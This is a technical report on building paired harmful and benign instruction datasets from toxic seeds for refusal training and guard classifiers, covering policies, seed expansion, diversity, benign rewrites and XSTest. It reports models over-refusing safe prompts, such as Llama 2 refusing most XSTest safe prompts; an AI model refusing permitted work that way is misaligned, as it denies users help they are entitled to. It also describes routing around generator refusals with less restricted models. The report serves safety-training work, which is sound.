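# Generating paired harmful and benign instructions from toxic seeds for safety training

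## What paired safety data is and how a pipeline produces it

Paired safety data matches each request that a language model should refuse with a similar-looking request that it should answer. Developers use these pairs to train models to tell the two apart and to test whether they can. People wrote some of the early collections by hand. Language models generate the larger recent ones by expanding a small set of harmful examples, called seeds, into many thousands of requests and writing an acceptable counterpart for each.

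The method builds on instruction tuning. A language model trained only on large amounts of ordinary text continues whatever text it receives and often doesn't do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers collect instructions with good replies and train the model to produce those replies. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, using 119 tasks that were new to it. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after, on a scale up to 100 that measures how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

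Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that several popular models of the time, tuned only to be helpful, also followed malicious instructions. Their remedy was refusal training, which fine-tunes an assistant to decline harmful instructions and answer the others. They took questions that people had written to provoke chatbots, had ChatGPT turn them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write the replies. One instruction is to list the worst insults, and the reply declines and recommends kindness. A few hundred such items, about 3% of the training examples, made Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks.

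The other use of the data is to train a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The application running the classifier then uses the label to determine whether to block the request, log it or pass it to a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that reads only the user's prompt, before the main model receives it.

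### Two kinds of error

Either system can let a harmful request through, which is a false negative if "harmful" is the positive label, or stop a benign one, which is a false positive. The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the system stops. The smaller of the two guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* averages a false negative rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% over seven benchmarks.

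Because most prompts are benign, a guard with a low false positive rate can still block many of them. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is harmful and those two rates hold in use. Out of 10,000 prompts, the guard would stop about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 426 of the 9,900 benign ones.

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that should get an answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large machine-generated test of the problem, defines it for assistants as withholding a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible.

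The running example in this report comes from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first draft of rules for how its models should behave. One user asks, "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" The model should decline. Another user, who runs a small shop, asks, "What are some popular shoplifting methods I should look out for?" The model should list some. Both prompts contain the word "shoplifting" and ask about methods, and their answers would share some content. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse advice meant for shopkeepers, but treats this as misuse by the person rather than an error by the model. The line between the two prompts is therefore a policy decision that can't be recovered from their vocabulary.

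### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual test for over-refusal. It is a small, hand-written set of 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, all using the vocabulary of unsafe requests. Some contain words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), while others have a harmless target (how to kill weeds) or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The remaining types cover figures of speech, definitions, historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination, and private details of public bodies or fictional characters.

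A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on those 250 safe prompts, so the test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, a prompt about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. There are fewer unsafe prompts because, in the discrimination and privacy types, each one is contrasted with two safe prompts.

Röttger and colleagues sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model declines but then answers anyway. With Meta's original recommended system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. An unguarded Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones, so the results on safe and unsafe prompts need to be read together.

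They attributed the false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words regardless of what the sentence means. They could not confirm this because Meta had not published the training data.

XSTest contains only single English questions, so a good result does not show that a model is well calibrated elsewhere. Cui and colleagues noted in 2025 that the newer Llama 3 could already answer nearly all of the safe prompts, but the test is still useful for catching damage done by a particular round of training. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers use all 250 safe prompts and others use a subset, and the scoring method also affects the result. For Llama 2, matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave a refusal rate of 48.4%, while human annotators counted 59.6%, including partial refusals.

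### Why harmful examples alone fail

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the reply in the data. If the model can only refuse or answer, and r(x) is the probability that it refuses prompt x, then the loss on a harmful prompt paired with a refusal is −ln r(x). This loss falls towards zero as r(x) approaches 1, whatever the reason for the refusal. If the data contains only such pairs, a model that refuses every prompt mentioning shoplifting does as well as one that refuses a thief asking how to shoplift but answers a shopkeeper asking how to prevent it, because the data includes no questions like the shopkeeper's.

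Now add the benign counterpart x′ with a helpful reply. The loss on the pair becomes

−ln r(x) − ln(1 − r(x′)).

A model that reacts only to the topic must give both prompts the same refusal probability r, so its lowest possible loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, at r = ½. To bring the loss close to zero, a model has to separate the prompts using something that differs between them. The developer hopes it will use the purpose of the request, but length or style would lower the loss equally well if they also differ.

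Adding ordinary helpful examples to the training data is a weaker remedy. They penalise a model for refusing everything, but few of them mention theft or weapons, so the model can still learn to refuse any request on those topics. The results of Bianchi and colleagues fit this account. When they mixed 2,000 safety examples into a general instruction dataset, the model gave exaggeratedly cautious replies to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts. They suspected that the training set had too few examples like these prompts.

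Training on refusals alone can make a model refuse many safe prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that refuses requests for political manipulation and still answers factual questions about politics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful political prompts with refusals. Refusal of such prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe replies on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts also rose, from 5 to 185. In their experiments, adding pairs reduced false refusals near the boundary but also somewhat reduced refusals of harmful prompts.

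### The pipeline

Building such a dataset involves eight steps. Developers carry them out in different ways, and some merge two of them.

1. Policy. People write down what the model should refuse and what it should answer within the same topic. A policy on theft might bar help with stealing and allow advice on preventing it. The policy in *HaloGuard 1.0* has 2,940 subcategories, and the harmful ones list the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with them. For arson these include fire investigation.

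2. Seeds. People write a small set of harmful instructions or take them from existing datasets, or else a language model drafts them. The request for shoplifting tips would make a typical seed.

3. Harmful instructions. A generator, the language model that writes instructions for the dataset, expands the seeds. López-Ávila and colleagues worked down from topic to subtopic to intention and then had the generator phrase the request in the voice of a particular persona. With controls on length and style, this gave them 40,293 harmful training prompts.

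4. Benign counterparts. A generator rewrites each harmful instruction so that the topic and much of the wording stay and the purpose changes. A shared identifier keeps the two halves linked.

5. Replies. A reply writer produces a refusal for the harmful half and an answer for the benign half. López-Ávila and colleagues gave this role to the very model they were about to train, with an added instruction to refuse when the prompt was harmful. A guard that reads only prompts needs no replies, since its training target is the label.

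6. Filtering. A judge, which may be a model or a person, decides whether each item fits its label. Some rewrites meant to be benign still ask for something harmful, and some supposed refusals help after all. Simple programs remove duplicates and broken text.

7. Splitting. A program divides the data into training and test parts. Both halves of a pair must land on the same side, or the model meets at test time a topic and wording that it has already seen, and the score comes out too high. This fault is called split leakage. The program behind *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps together everything that descends from one idea, translations included.

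8. Training. Developers fine-tune the assistant or the guard and then measure both kinds of error.

A developer may want to use different models for the harmful and benign sides because a model with strong safety training tends to refuse to write harmful requests. For this reason, Cui and colleagues generated their toxic seeds with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with fewer restrictions, instead of GPT-4. But a model that will write harmful requests may not be good at judging which requests a policy allows, and the benign side requires that judgment. Restrictions can also interfere with scoring. When Röttger and colleagues tried GPT-4 as an automatic scorer, it refused to classify 11 of the most unsafe replies.

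However, using two generators can give each label its own writing style, and the trained model can then learn to tell the labels apart by style. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead uses a single call to one generator to write both halves, so that they share tone and vocabulary. Cui and colleagues also kept Mixtral for the benign rewrites and used three other models only as judges. Using one generator for both halves and a different model as judge looks like the better default when a single generator can write both well.

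### Matching prompts with replies

A prompt can be harmful or benign, and the reply can be a refusal or a helpful answer, which makes four combinations. OpenAI printed all four for the shoplifting example, with an ideal and a non-ideal reply to each user. Refusal training by imitation needs only the two ideal replies, because the model learns to copy the replies it is trained on. The non-ideal replies are useful for training systems that assess replies, such as a guard that checks the assistant's output or a reward model, which scores replies so that later training can favour the better ones.

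| Prompt | Reply | Shoplifting example | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Declines to help the thief | Target in refusal training; safe example for a guard that reads replies |
| Harmful | Helpful | Tells the thief how to avoid notice | Unsafe example for a guard that reads replies; worse reply for a reward model |
| Benign | Helpful | Tells the shop owner what to watch for | Target in refusal training; safe example for a guard that reads replies |
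| Benign | Refusal | Turns the shop owner away | Example of over-refusal for a refusal detector; worse reply for a reward model |

Mixing up these uses does damage. Bianchi and colleagues examined a chat model whose training data included conversations that Anthropic had released with a warning against training assistants on them. In one of these conversations, a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, and the assistant neither refuses nor answers, but replies that it is not familiar with stealing convenience store items. The chat model had learned to respond similarly, and often told users who gave it unsafe instructions that it did not understand the question.

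### Where the method came from

Paired training examples predate chat assistants. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews so that negative reviews became positive and positive ones negative, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural classifier trained on the original reviews correctly labelled 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. It had relied on cues such as a film's genre, which correlate with the verdict in the data but do not express it. When trained on both versions, the classifier correctly labelled 81.7% of the original test reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones. The edits had put the same genre words in both positive and negative reviews, just as a good benign counterpart puts the word "shoplifting" in a benign instruction as well as a harmful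 one.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied small label-changing edits to test data. A contrast set is a group of inputs similar to one test item, most with a different correct label, and a model passes only if it gets every member right. Accuracy fell by as much as 25% on some of the ten datasets they tried. They deliberately kept contrast sets out of training, and they advised against automating the edits because a program that could change an example's correct label would usually need to be able to do the task already. Today's generators often can do the task, but the objection still applies at the edges of a policy, where a generator and a judge with the same blind spot will pass it on to the trained model.

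*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) introduced machine generation of matched toxic and benign text. In data gathered from the web, minority groups are mentioned mostly in hateful posts, so classifiers trained on it learn to flag the mention itself. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected toxic and benign example sentences for 13 groups and had GPT-3 write more like them, which gave 274,186 statements in nearly equal numbers for each group. The toxic and benign statements are matched only by group, not one to one, and they are not instructions, which refusal training needs.

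The technique for generating instructions from seeds comes from Wang and colleagues. They wrote 175 tasks by hand. In each round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and showed them to GPT-3 as examples for writing new ones. A new instruction entered the pool only if its wording was different enough from every instruction already there. The loop ended with 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task but only 58% of the replies were correct, an early sign that replies need closer checking than prompts.

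They also ran into a problem that affects safety data. GPT-3 mostly produced inputs of one class when asked to write inputs for a classification task, so they fixed the label first and had the model write text to fit it. Pipelines for paired data likewise choose "harmful" or "benign" before generating the text. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) then extended the loop to adversarial instructions. To get more varied instructions from the seeds, it removed duplicate topics and then had a model write new instructions for a given topic and type.

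## Choosing seeds and generating the harmful instructions

If a builder asks a model for "harmful prompts" without defining "harmful", the output will cover the obvious cases and treat the doubtful ones in ways nobody has checked. Builders therefore start with a written policy. It has to be more exact than a policy for human readers because the generator will apply it thousands of times with no one clarifying ambiguous wording.

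### The policy as a specification

Moderation datasets have usually started from collected text, which people then label according to a policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead started with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that describe restricted and permitted content, and had a model generate training prompts from it. In their chemical weapons example, acquiring restricted chemicals is restricted and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples to turn up in traffic. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal.

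A general principle, such as telling a model to be helpful and honest and not to help make weapons, may guide behaviour, but it doesn't settle which of two similar requests counts as harmful. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), which gives that example, proposes a separate constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, and each rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise be undecided. The same document supplies the labelling guidelines, the prompts for automatic classification and the test cases, which helps to keep them consistent. A constitution for theft would have to cover the shop owner from the running example, a novelist whose character steals, and a customer who wonders whether eating a grape before paying is a crime.

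*HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, applies the idea to a general-purpose guard. Its constitution has 46 policy files, 29 on harmful topics and 17 on ordinary subjects such as programming and daily life. The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, about six per category. One of the 29 harmful-topic files covers property crime and theft, which would include shoplifting. Each of these 29 files also has a part for permitted requests on the same topic, so many of their 2,416 subcategories are harmless. The printed sample, on violence, has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones.

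The generator works on one subcategory at a time. Each subcategory has a short description, the legitimate uses that are easily confused with it, and a list of words that harmful and legitimate requests share. It also has settings for whether the request is direct, fictional or hypothetical, how much detail it seeks, and whether the answer should be prose, a list or questions and answers. A sample subcategory on arson has three options for each setting, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A harmless one on business idioms such as "crush the competition" has only two. That difference would make a fictional frame a sign of harm, so the pipeline also puts fictional frames around harmless prompts.

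Each policy also has one of four risk tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Room for legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; child sexual abuse material | Narrow |
| High | Violence, offensive hacking, weapons | Some |
| Moderate | Drugs, fraud | Broad |
| Sensitive | Self-harm, hate speech | Depends on context, with a high risk of false positives |

The tier determines how much of a topic counts as harmless and how the builders mix its data. The guard's verdict is either safe or unsafe in every tier.

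### What fine categories buy and cost

Earlier open guards used roughly 9 to 14 categories. A generator given a category as broad as theft tends to return a few stock requests, most of which may be about shoplifting. Listing receipt fraud, parcel theft and stolen bicycles separately forces it to cover each one. Narrow categories also make benign counterparts easier to write, since "avoiding notice while shoplifting" has an obvious innocent version and "theft" does not. After training, the builder can use error rates by subcategory to find where the guard fails and generate more data there.

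A drawback of finer divisions is that each subcategory gets fewer records. The *HaloGuard 1.0* corpus has about 1.26 million records, but only 469,859 of those in its training and evaluation sets are in English. That is roughly 160 per subcategory, counting both labels and every reformatted version of the same prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a target count for each subcategory and repeats records from the small ones, although repetition adds weight without adding variety. The line between harmful and benign may also fall in different places in neighbouring subcategories, and every extra line is another chance to mislabel an item. To limit this, *HaloGuard 1.0* ties each harmful subcategory to its legitimate neighbours and has a judge check each item.

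*HaloGuard 1.0* justifies such fine categories mostly by argument. Its guard scored higher on average than larger open competitors, but they also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the categories contributed. A small team could reasonably start with a few dozen subcategories and split any whose output becomes repetitive or whose error rate is unusually high.

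### Where seeds come from

A seed gives the generator an example of what a request looks like, and it may also determine the topic of the generated request. How much the choice of seeds matters depends on whether the pipeline uses them for both purposes.

Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, used seeds mainly to show the form an instruction should take. Their method, PT-ALIGN, needs fewer than 50 human annotations. Gemini-1.0-pro, a Google model, wrote ten seed instructions, one for each of ten domains of harm taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The model undergoing training then listed ten topics per domain and, with the seeds as examples, wrote instructions on each topic, producing 16,020 in total. The team tried three sets of seeds and found that the choice had little effect on the results. This is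 probably because the list of topics had already determined the subjects. If so, better seeds would not have helped with a harm that was missing from the ten domains.

In Cui and colleagues' pipeline, the seeds also determine the subjects. The generator rewrites each toxic seed directly into benign prompts, so a subject absent from the seeds will usually be absent from both the harmful and the benign prompts. Self-Instruct lies between the two, because its growing pool can cover more subjects over time, but each round starts from instructions already in the pool.

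Human seed writers can supply unusual cases and local knowledge, and the dataset's builder can ask them what they meant. But they are slow and fall into habits. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) complain in *SAGE-RT* that human-written safety collections consist mostly of direct questions, which current models easily recognise as harmful.

Existing datasets are cheap and often contain real phrasing, but their coverage is uneven. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the instructions in six of them into 100 kinds of malicious intent. They measured how evenly the instructions were spread by entropy,

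H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of instructions in category k. The quantity 2ᴴ converts this into a number of equally full categories, which is easier to read. The least even dataset had an entropy of 5.08, equivalent to about 34 full categories out of 100. The most even of the six, WildChat, which contains real users' conversations, scored 5.56, or about 47. A collection written by people for Anthropic scored 5.51 and a machine-generated one, AART, 5.19, so neither kind of author guarantees good coverage. These figures depend on how one model drew up and applied the categories. An even spread is also a choice by the builder, since people don't request every kind of harm equally often.

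The labels in an outside dataset reflect the policy of the team that made them, and a prompt that one team labelled harmful may be acceptable to another. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore uses outside prompts mainly as models of style and as difficult harmless examples, and draws the line between harmful and harmless using only its own constitution. It takes material only from the training portions of public benchmarks and keeps anything derived from that material out of its final test set.

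*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a less common source, safe texts that a model rewrites to fit one named category of harm but not a closely related one. A text might become harassment but not a threat, for example. This gives the builder ordinary subjects to start from and teaches a guard to distinguish neighbouring categories. However, the model may not have written the safe original, so the two versions can differ in style as well as in harm.

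Models can also write the seeds themselves. Cui and colleagues generated 2,000 seeds for each of ten categories before removing duplicates, far more than a small team could write by hand. The weakness is that these seeds reflect what the model is most likely to generate. The PT-ALIGN result suggests spending limited human time on the list of topics before the wording of individual seeds, though this result comes from a single pipeline.

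### Expanding the seeds

The simplest method is to name a category and ask for a batch of instructions. Cui and colleagues asked for 20 at a time. Batches of 50 became repetitive, while smaller batches required too many requests and produced repeats from one batch to the next. At 20 per request, 2,000 seeds per category take 100 requests. The best batch size will differ for newer models, but the trade-off remains because the model has access to its earlier instructions only within the same request.

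Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured repetition across separate requests, using material unrelated to safety. They asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% nearly duplicated one from the first 50. The figure was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so a builder has to measure the rate for each category.

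To count near-duplicates they used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. They treated two items as duplicates if this exceeded 0.85. Word-overlap measures are cheaper, and Wu and colleagues used one to filter their instructions, but they miss paraphrases. "Tips for getting away with shoplifting" and "how to take things from a store unnoticed" have hardly a word in common and make the same request.

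Removing duplicates after generation doesn't stop the generator from producing more. Lingo and Chhajer therefore rebuilt the prompt for every batch. It listed the ten most recent items to avoid, five examples from overcrowded areas and the categories with the fewest items so far. The model also estimated how likely another model would be to suggest the same idea, and a filter dropped anything at 10% or above. In a test of the separate parts, the full system had no near-duplicates between early and late batches, compared with 5.6% for plain prompting. This result is partly built in, because the system rejects candidates at the same threshold that defines a duplicate. The full system's output also formed 17 or 18 distinct clusters of ideas on every run, compared with 2 to 17 for plain prompting, which is stronger evidence. Neither duplicate removal nor changing the prompt was enough alone.

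A good benign counterpart is close to its harmful instruction in topic and wording, so a filter that removes duplicates based on meaning may delete one of the two. The builder should compare harmful instructions only with one another, preferably before anyone writes the counterparts.

### Mode collapse and its remedies

The repetition is a symptom of mode collapse, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) defines as output with limited variety in language and content. Mode collapse matters more for safety data than for most other kinds, because much of the value of safety data lies in rare and difficult requests, which ordinary sampling produces least often. According to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), researchers first noticed the problem in language models after the introduction of post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

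Generated safety data can repeat the same openings and formats. Kumar and colleagues found that AART's generator repeatedly used the same kind of document and began many requests with the same words, such as "how to get away with". A model trained on these requests might learn to refuse any request with that opening, including a harmless question about how to get away with wearing trainers to the office.

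Collapsed models can still produce variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. The models repeated themselves on common forms and subjects, but came close to human diversity when the prompt was unusual. Builders can therefore get more variety by making the request itself unusual. They sometimes raise the temperature instead, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. Lingo and Chhajer point out that this changes the phrasing more than the ideas, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* adds that it can lower quality in other respects.

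#### Topic hierarchies

Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI took an existing scheme of six broad harms and 32 subcategories and had a model split it into 320 narrower topics (279 according to their abstract). A model first wrote articles, blog posts, book summaries and social media posts on each topic, and another model then generated instructions from these texts. An article on shoplifting would probably mention security tags and resale, and each could become the subject of its own instruction.

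The second model extracted nine types of request from every text. These included direct questions, questions about one part of a task and requests with particular constraints. The model then revised the requests over several rounds to make them less alike. The number of requests is the number of texts times nine times the number of rounds, which is how the team reached 51,000 prompts on more than 1,500 topics. The method finds subjects that nobody put on the original list, but it also produces a library of harmful articles, which a pipeline that writes requests directly avoids.

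#### Personas

Wu and colleagues varied the person making the request. For each of 14 domains of harm, a model described a scenario, inferred a character from it, and added an occupation, personality, opinions and life history. It then generated other people connected to that character, which extended the set beyond the original domains, and wrote requests in each person's voice. For example, a reseller and a bored teenager would ask about shoplifting for different reasons and in different words. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, has 26,311 examples. A companion set of 18,773, TRIDENT-EDGE, adds adversarial rewordings.

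TRIDENT-CORE scored 6.21 on the entropy measure, equivalent to about 74 equally full categories, compared with 47 for the best earlier dataset. The gain in vocabulary was less clear. TRIDENT-CORE led on some measures, but it scored 38.65 on an index of lexical diversity, below WildChat's 46.22. *Synonymix* (2026) points to the same limit. It had a model write life stories for many personas, and although the facts differed, the structure and style were much alike, and several stories contained the same fluorescent lamp and kitchen floor. Asking the model for less probable stories did not remove the resemblance. Personas seem to widen the range of subjects more reliably than the range of styles.

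The filter after generation can narrow the range again. Wu and colleagues kept only instructions that Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, labelled unsafe. This easily removes harmless items, but it also removes harms that Llama Guard 3 doesn't recognise, which are the ones new training data should include. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly object that methods that define safety as agreement with an existing guard can't express a boundary the guard hasn't learned.

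#### Length, style and several generators

Personas barely change the style of the prompts, so builders control it separately. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the generator receives a real or benchmark prompt on a related subject and imitates its length, tone and vocabulary. The program draws these examples evenly from its sources so that the largest one doesn't dominate the style, and it assigns each new prompt a length band. Models tended to write about one band longer than requested, so the builders asked for shorter prompts than they wanted and kept very short ones from being expanded. These controls also make synthetic prompts look more like real traffic.

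Every model tends to repeat certain phrases, and a builder can make any one model's phrases less common in the dataset by using several generators. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses different models for different language groups, for example Grok 4.20 for European languages and a large Qwen model for Chinese and Hindi. It does this to get good translations, and the text in any one language still has one model's style. To vary the style within a language, the builder would have to split each topic among several models. Each model would also have to write both the harmful and the benign instruction in its pairs, so that its style doesn't reveal the label.

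### When the generator declines

Because safety-trained models tend to refuse to write harmful instructions, builders outside the large laboratories usually follow Cui and colleagues in using a less restricted open model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used an internal "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, and had another model filter out any remaining refusals. Even an "uncensored" model may refuse, as Kumar and colleagues found when two open models described that way declined many tasks.

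*ToxiLab* (2024) compared seven open models from six families on hate speech and political material that targets public figures. The success rate in the table is the share of a model's output that was a valid example of the harmful class.

| Model | Political | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | At least 65% | At most 10% |
| Llama-13B | At least 85% | At most 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | At least 70% | At least 85% |
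| Mistral-7B | At least 85% | At least 85% |
| Falcon-7B | At least 60% | At most 30% |
| Bloom-7B | At least 60% | At most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | At least 50% | Declined |

Only Mistral and Vicuna also satisfied human annotators on both kinds. Even their output was often repetitive and blunt, with little of the indirect hostility that makes real hate speech hard to detect. These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between the columns still matters. A model can be reliable on one topic and nearly useless on another, so a pilot on a single category doesn't reliably predict results on the rest. The study also used GPT-4 as a baseline generator of hate speech, although Cui and colleagues had ruled it out for writing toxic seeds, so willingness evidently varies with the task and perhaps with the version of the model.

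Refusals cause a selection effect: the topics that the generator declines go missing from the data. If a builder requests n_c items in category c and a share a_c of them succeeds, that category's share of the final dataset is

n_c a_c / Σₖ nₖ aₖ.

Suppose the builder asks Llama-13B for 1,000 political items and 1,000 hateful ones. At the rates in *ToxiLab*, at least 850 of the political items and at most 100 of the hateful ones would be usable, so hate speech would make up at most 10.5% of the dataset instead of the planned half. The builder could request more hateful items until the quota is full, but if the model declines the more serious requests within a category, the extra items will be more of the mild ones. The training data may then lack the cases that the policy was mainly written to stop.

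Refusals also unbalance the labels, because generators seldom decline to write the benign half. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, refusals during translation typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful records in each language, and more in languages with fewer resources. *HaloGuard 1.0* partly attributes the smaller guard's poor results on Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where it wrongly flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of safe prompts, to a shortage of harmful data, but its own figures don't support this well. Harmful records make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data for these two groups but only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard wrongly flagged 22.5% of safe prompts. Something else must account for most of the difference, perhaps the quality of the translations.

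A refusal can also be mistaken for an instruction and added to the dataset. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a Swahili refusal that was stored as a harmless prompt because the filter looked only for English phrases. The new filter compares the meaning of each output with 16 standard refusals.

To see the selection effect, a builder has to record how many items the pipeline requested in each subcategory, how many the generator declined and how many later filters removed, because the finished dataset doesn't show what is missing. If one model declines a topic, people can write the examples or the builder can use an existing dataset. Dropping every prompt for which a later step fails can cause the same kind of loss. López-Ávila and colleagues call this a coverage gap, and they repair the failed generations to keep the prompts in the data.

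### Handling the data

A harmful instruction is usually much less dangerous than an answer to it. For example, the question "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" doesn't help anyone shoplift. The easiest precaution is therefore to store instructions without harmful answers, which many uses don't need. Wu and colleagues pair each instruction only with a safe reply, and *HaloGuard 1.0* stores no replies.

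Other pipelines keep harmful text on purpose. Kumar and colleagues retain the source articles and the unsafe replies, and Xu and colleagues have the model write severely toxic answers so that training can make it less likely to produce them. If a builder needs such text, it is safer to store it separately from the instructions, so that people working on prompts never have to open it, and to delete intermediate articles after extracting the requests.

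Teams differ in how much they release. Cui and colleagues and Wu and colleagues published their datasets, which lets others check the labels and reuse the work. Sharma and colleagues described their general approach but withheld some details to protect the system. Open release is easy to defend for brief requests about common crimes but harder for detailed ones, because a request that lists materials and steps already contains part of its answer. As a compromise, a builder can publish the policy and a sample and give the full set to researchers who apply for it. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a chat model trained on conversations that carried a warning label, which shows that a label alone is weak protection.

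It is harder to decide whether to include the most dangerous categories, weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material. Leaving them out avoids creating the worst text, but the trained model then has no examples of the requests that would do the most damage if missed. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps both, in its critical tier. Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers specifically for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with an internal model and the resources of a large company. A small team without secure storage or specialist reviewers has good reason to exclude these categories and rely on a separate safeguard for them. It should then list the exclusions in the dataset's documentation, so that nobody takes a good overall score as evidence about harms the data never covered.

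## Generating the matched benign instructions

The benign instruction in each pair must stay on the same topic as the harmful one, keep much of its wording, and change its purpose so that the policy allows an answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls these properties topic preservation, surface preservation and intent inversion.

### Testing a match

The harmful half of the running example asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. Here are three possible counterparts.

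| Candidate | Same topic | Shared wording | Acceptable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shop owner asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting from the shop next door | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shop owner asks for tips on arranging the shelves | No | Only neutral words | Yes |

The request about the shop next door looks respectable because the person asking owns a shop, but it is still a request for help with theft. If it enters the dataset as benign, both instructions in the pair are requests for the same thing, and a model can lower its loss only by learning to comply when a user claims to own a shop, which anyone can claim.

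The question about shelves is correctly labeled but teaches the model very little. A model that refuses every instruction containing "shoplifting" already refuses the harmful instruction in the pair and answers the question about shelves. Its loss on the pair is therefore close to zero before training starts, so training on the pair does little to change the faulty rule.

The conditions conflict because keeping more of the harmful instruction's wording makes the harmful purpose more likely to remain, while changing more of it gives the model more ways to tell the halves apart without considering purpose. Kaushik and colleagues asked their editors to avoid unnecessary changes. *HaloGuard 1.0* allows larger changes so that the benign half reads like something a person might send.

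A program can catch only one of the two near misses. Cui and colleagues measured variety in their data with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the meanings of their words. Unrelated prompts score close to 0, while "How to kill mosquitoes" and "How to kill bedbugs" score 0.77. A builder could use this score to flag counterparts that have drifted as far as the shelves example. But the request about the shop next door would score high and pass, so finding that error takes a judge who knows the policy.

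### Rewriting a harmful seed

The most direct method is to give a generator a harmful seed and ask for a harmless version. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral rewrite each of their roughly 20,000 seeds five times, producing about 100,000 candidates. A panel of models then removed those that still looked harmful, leaving 80,000.

At first they simply asked Mixtral for five safe prompts that would trigger refusals, and this failed in two ways. Mixtral often moved the crime into fiction, so that a question about stealing a car became a request for the detailed steps of stealing a car in a movie, which would have much the same answer. It also tended to add words such as "safe" and "legal". Sometimes it left a harmful request intact and attached a clause about complying with regulations.

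The final instruction bans fictional and theoretical framing, words that label a request as safe ("legal", "ethical") or harmful ("illegal", "malicious"), and words such as "however" and "but" that reverse the meaning partway through. The team added five worked examples, chosen from the model's own better rewrites, and found that using more than five did not help further. In one example, a question about breaking into a house becomes a request for help from someone who has lost the keys to their own home. That pair meets all three conditions. The topic is still getting into a locked house, and the situation makes the new purpose clear without a label.

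Asking for five rewrites at once also helped. A single rewrite was often a paraphrase of the harmful seed. A batch of five tended to range from versions close to the seed to much safer ones, and later filtering could remove those that were too close.

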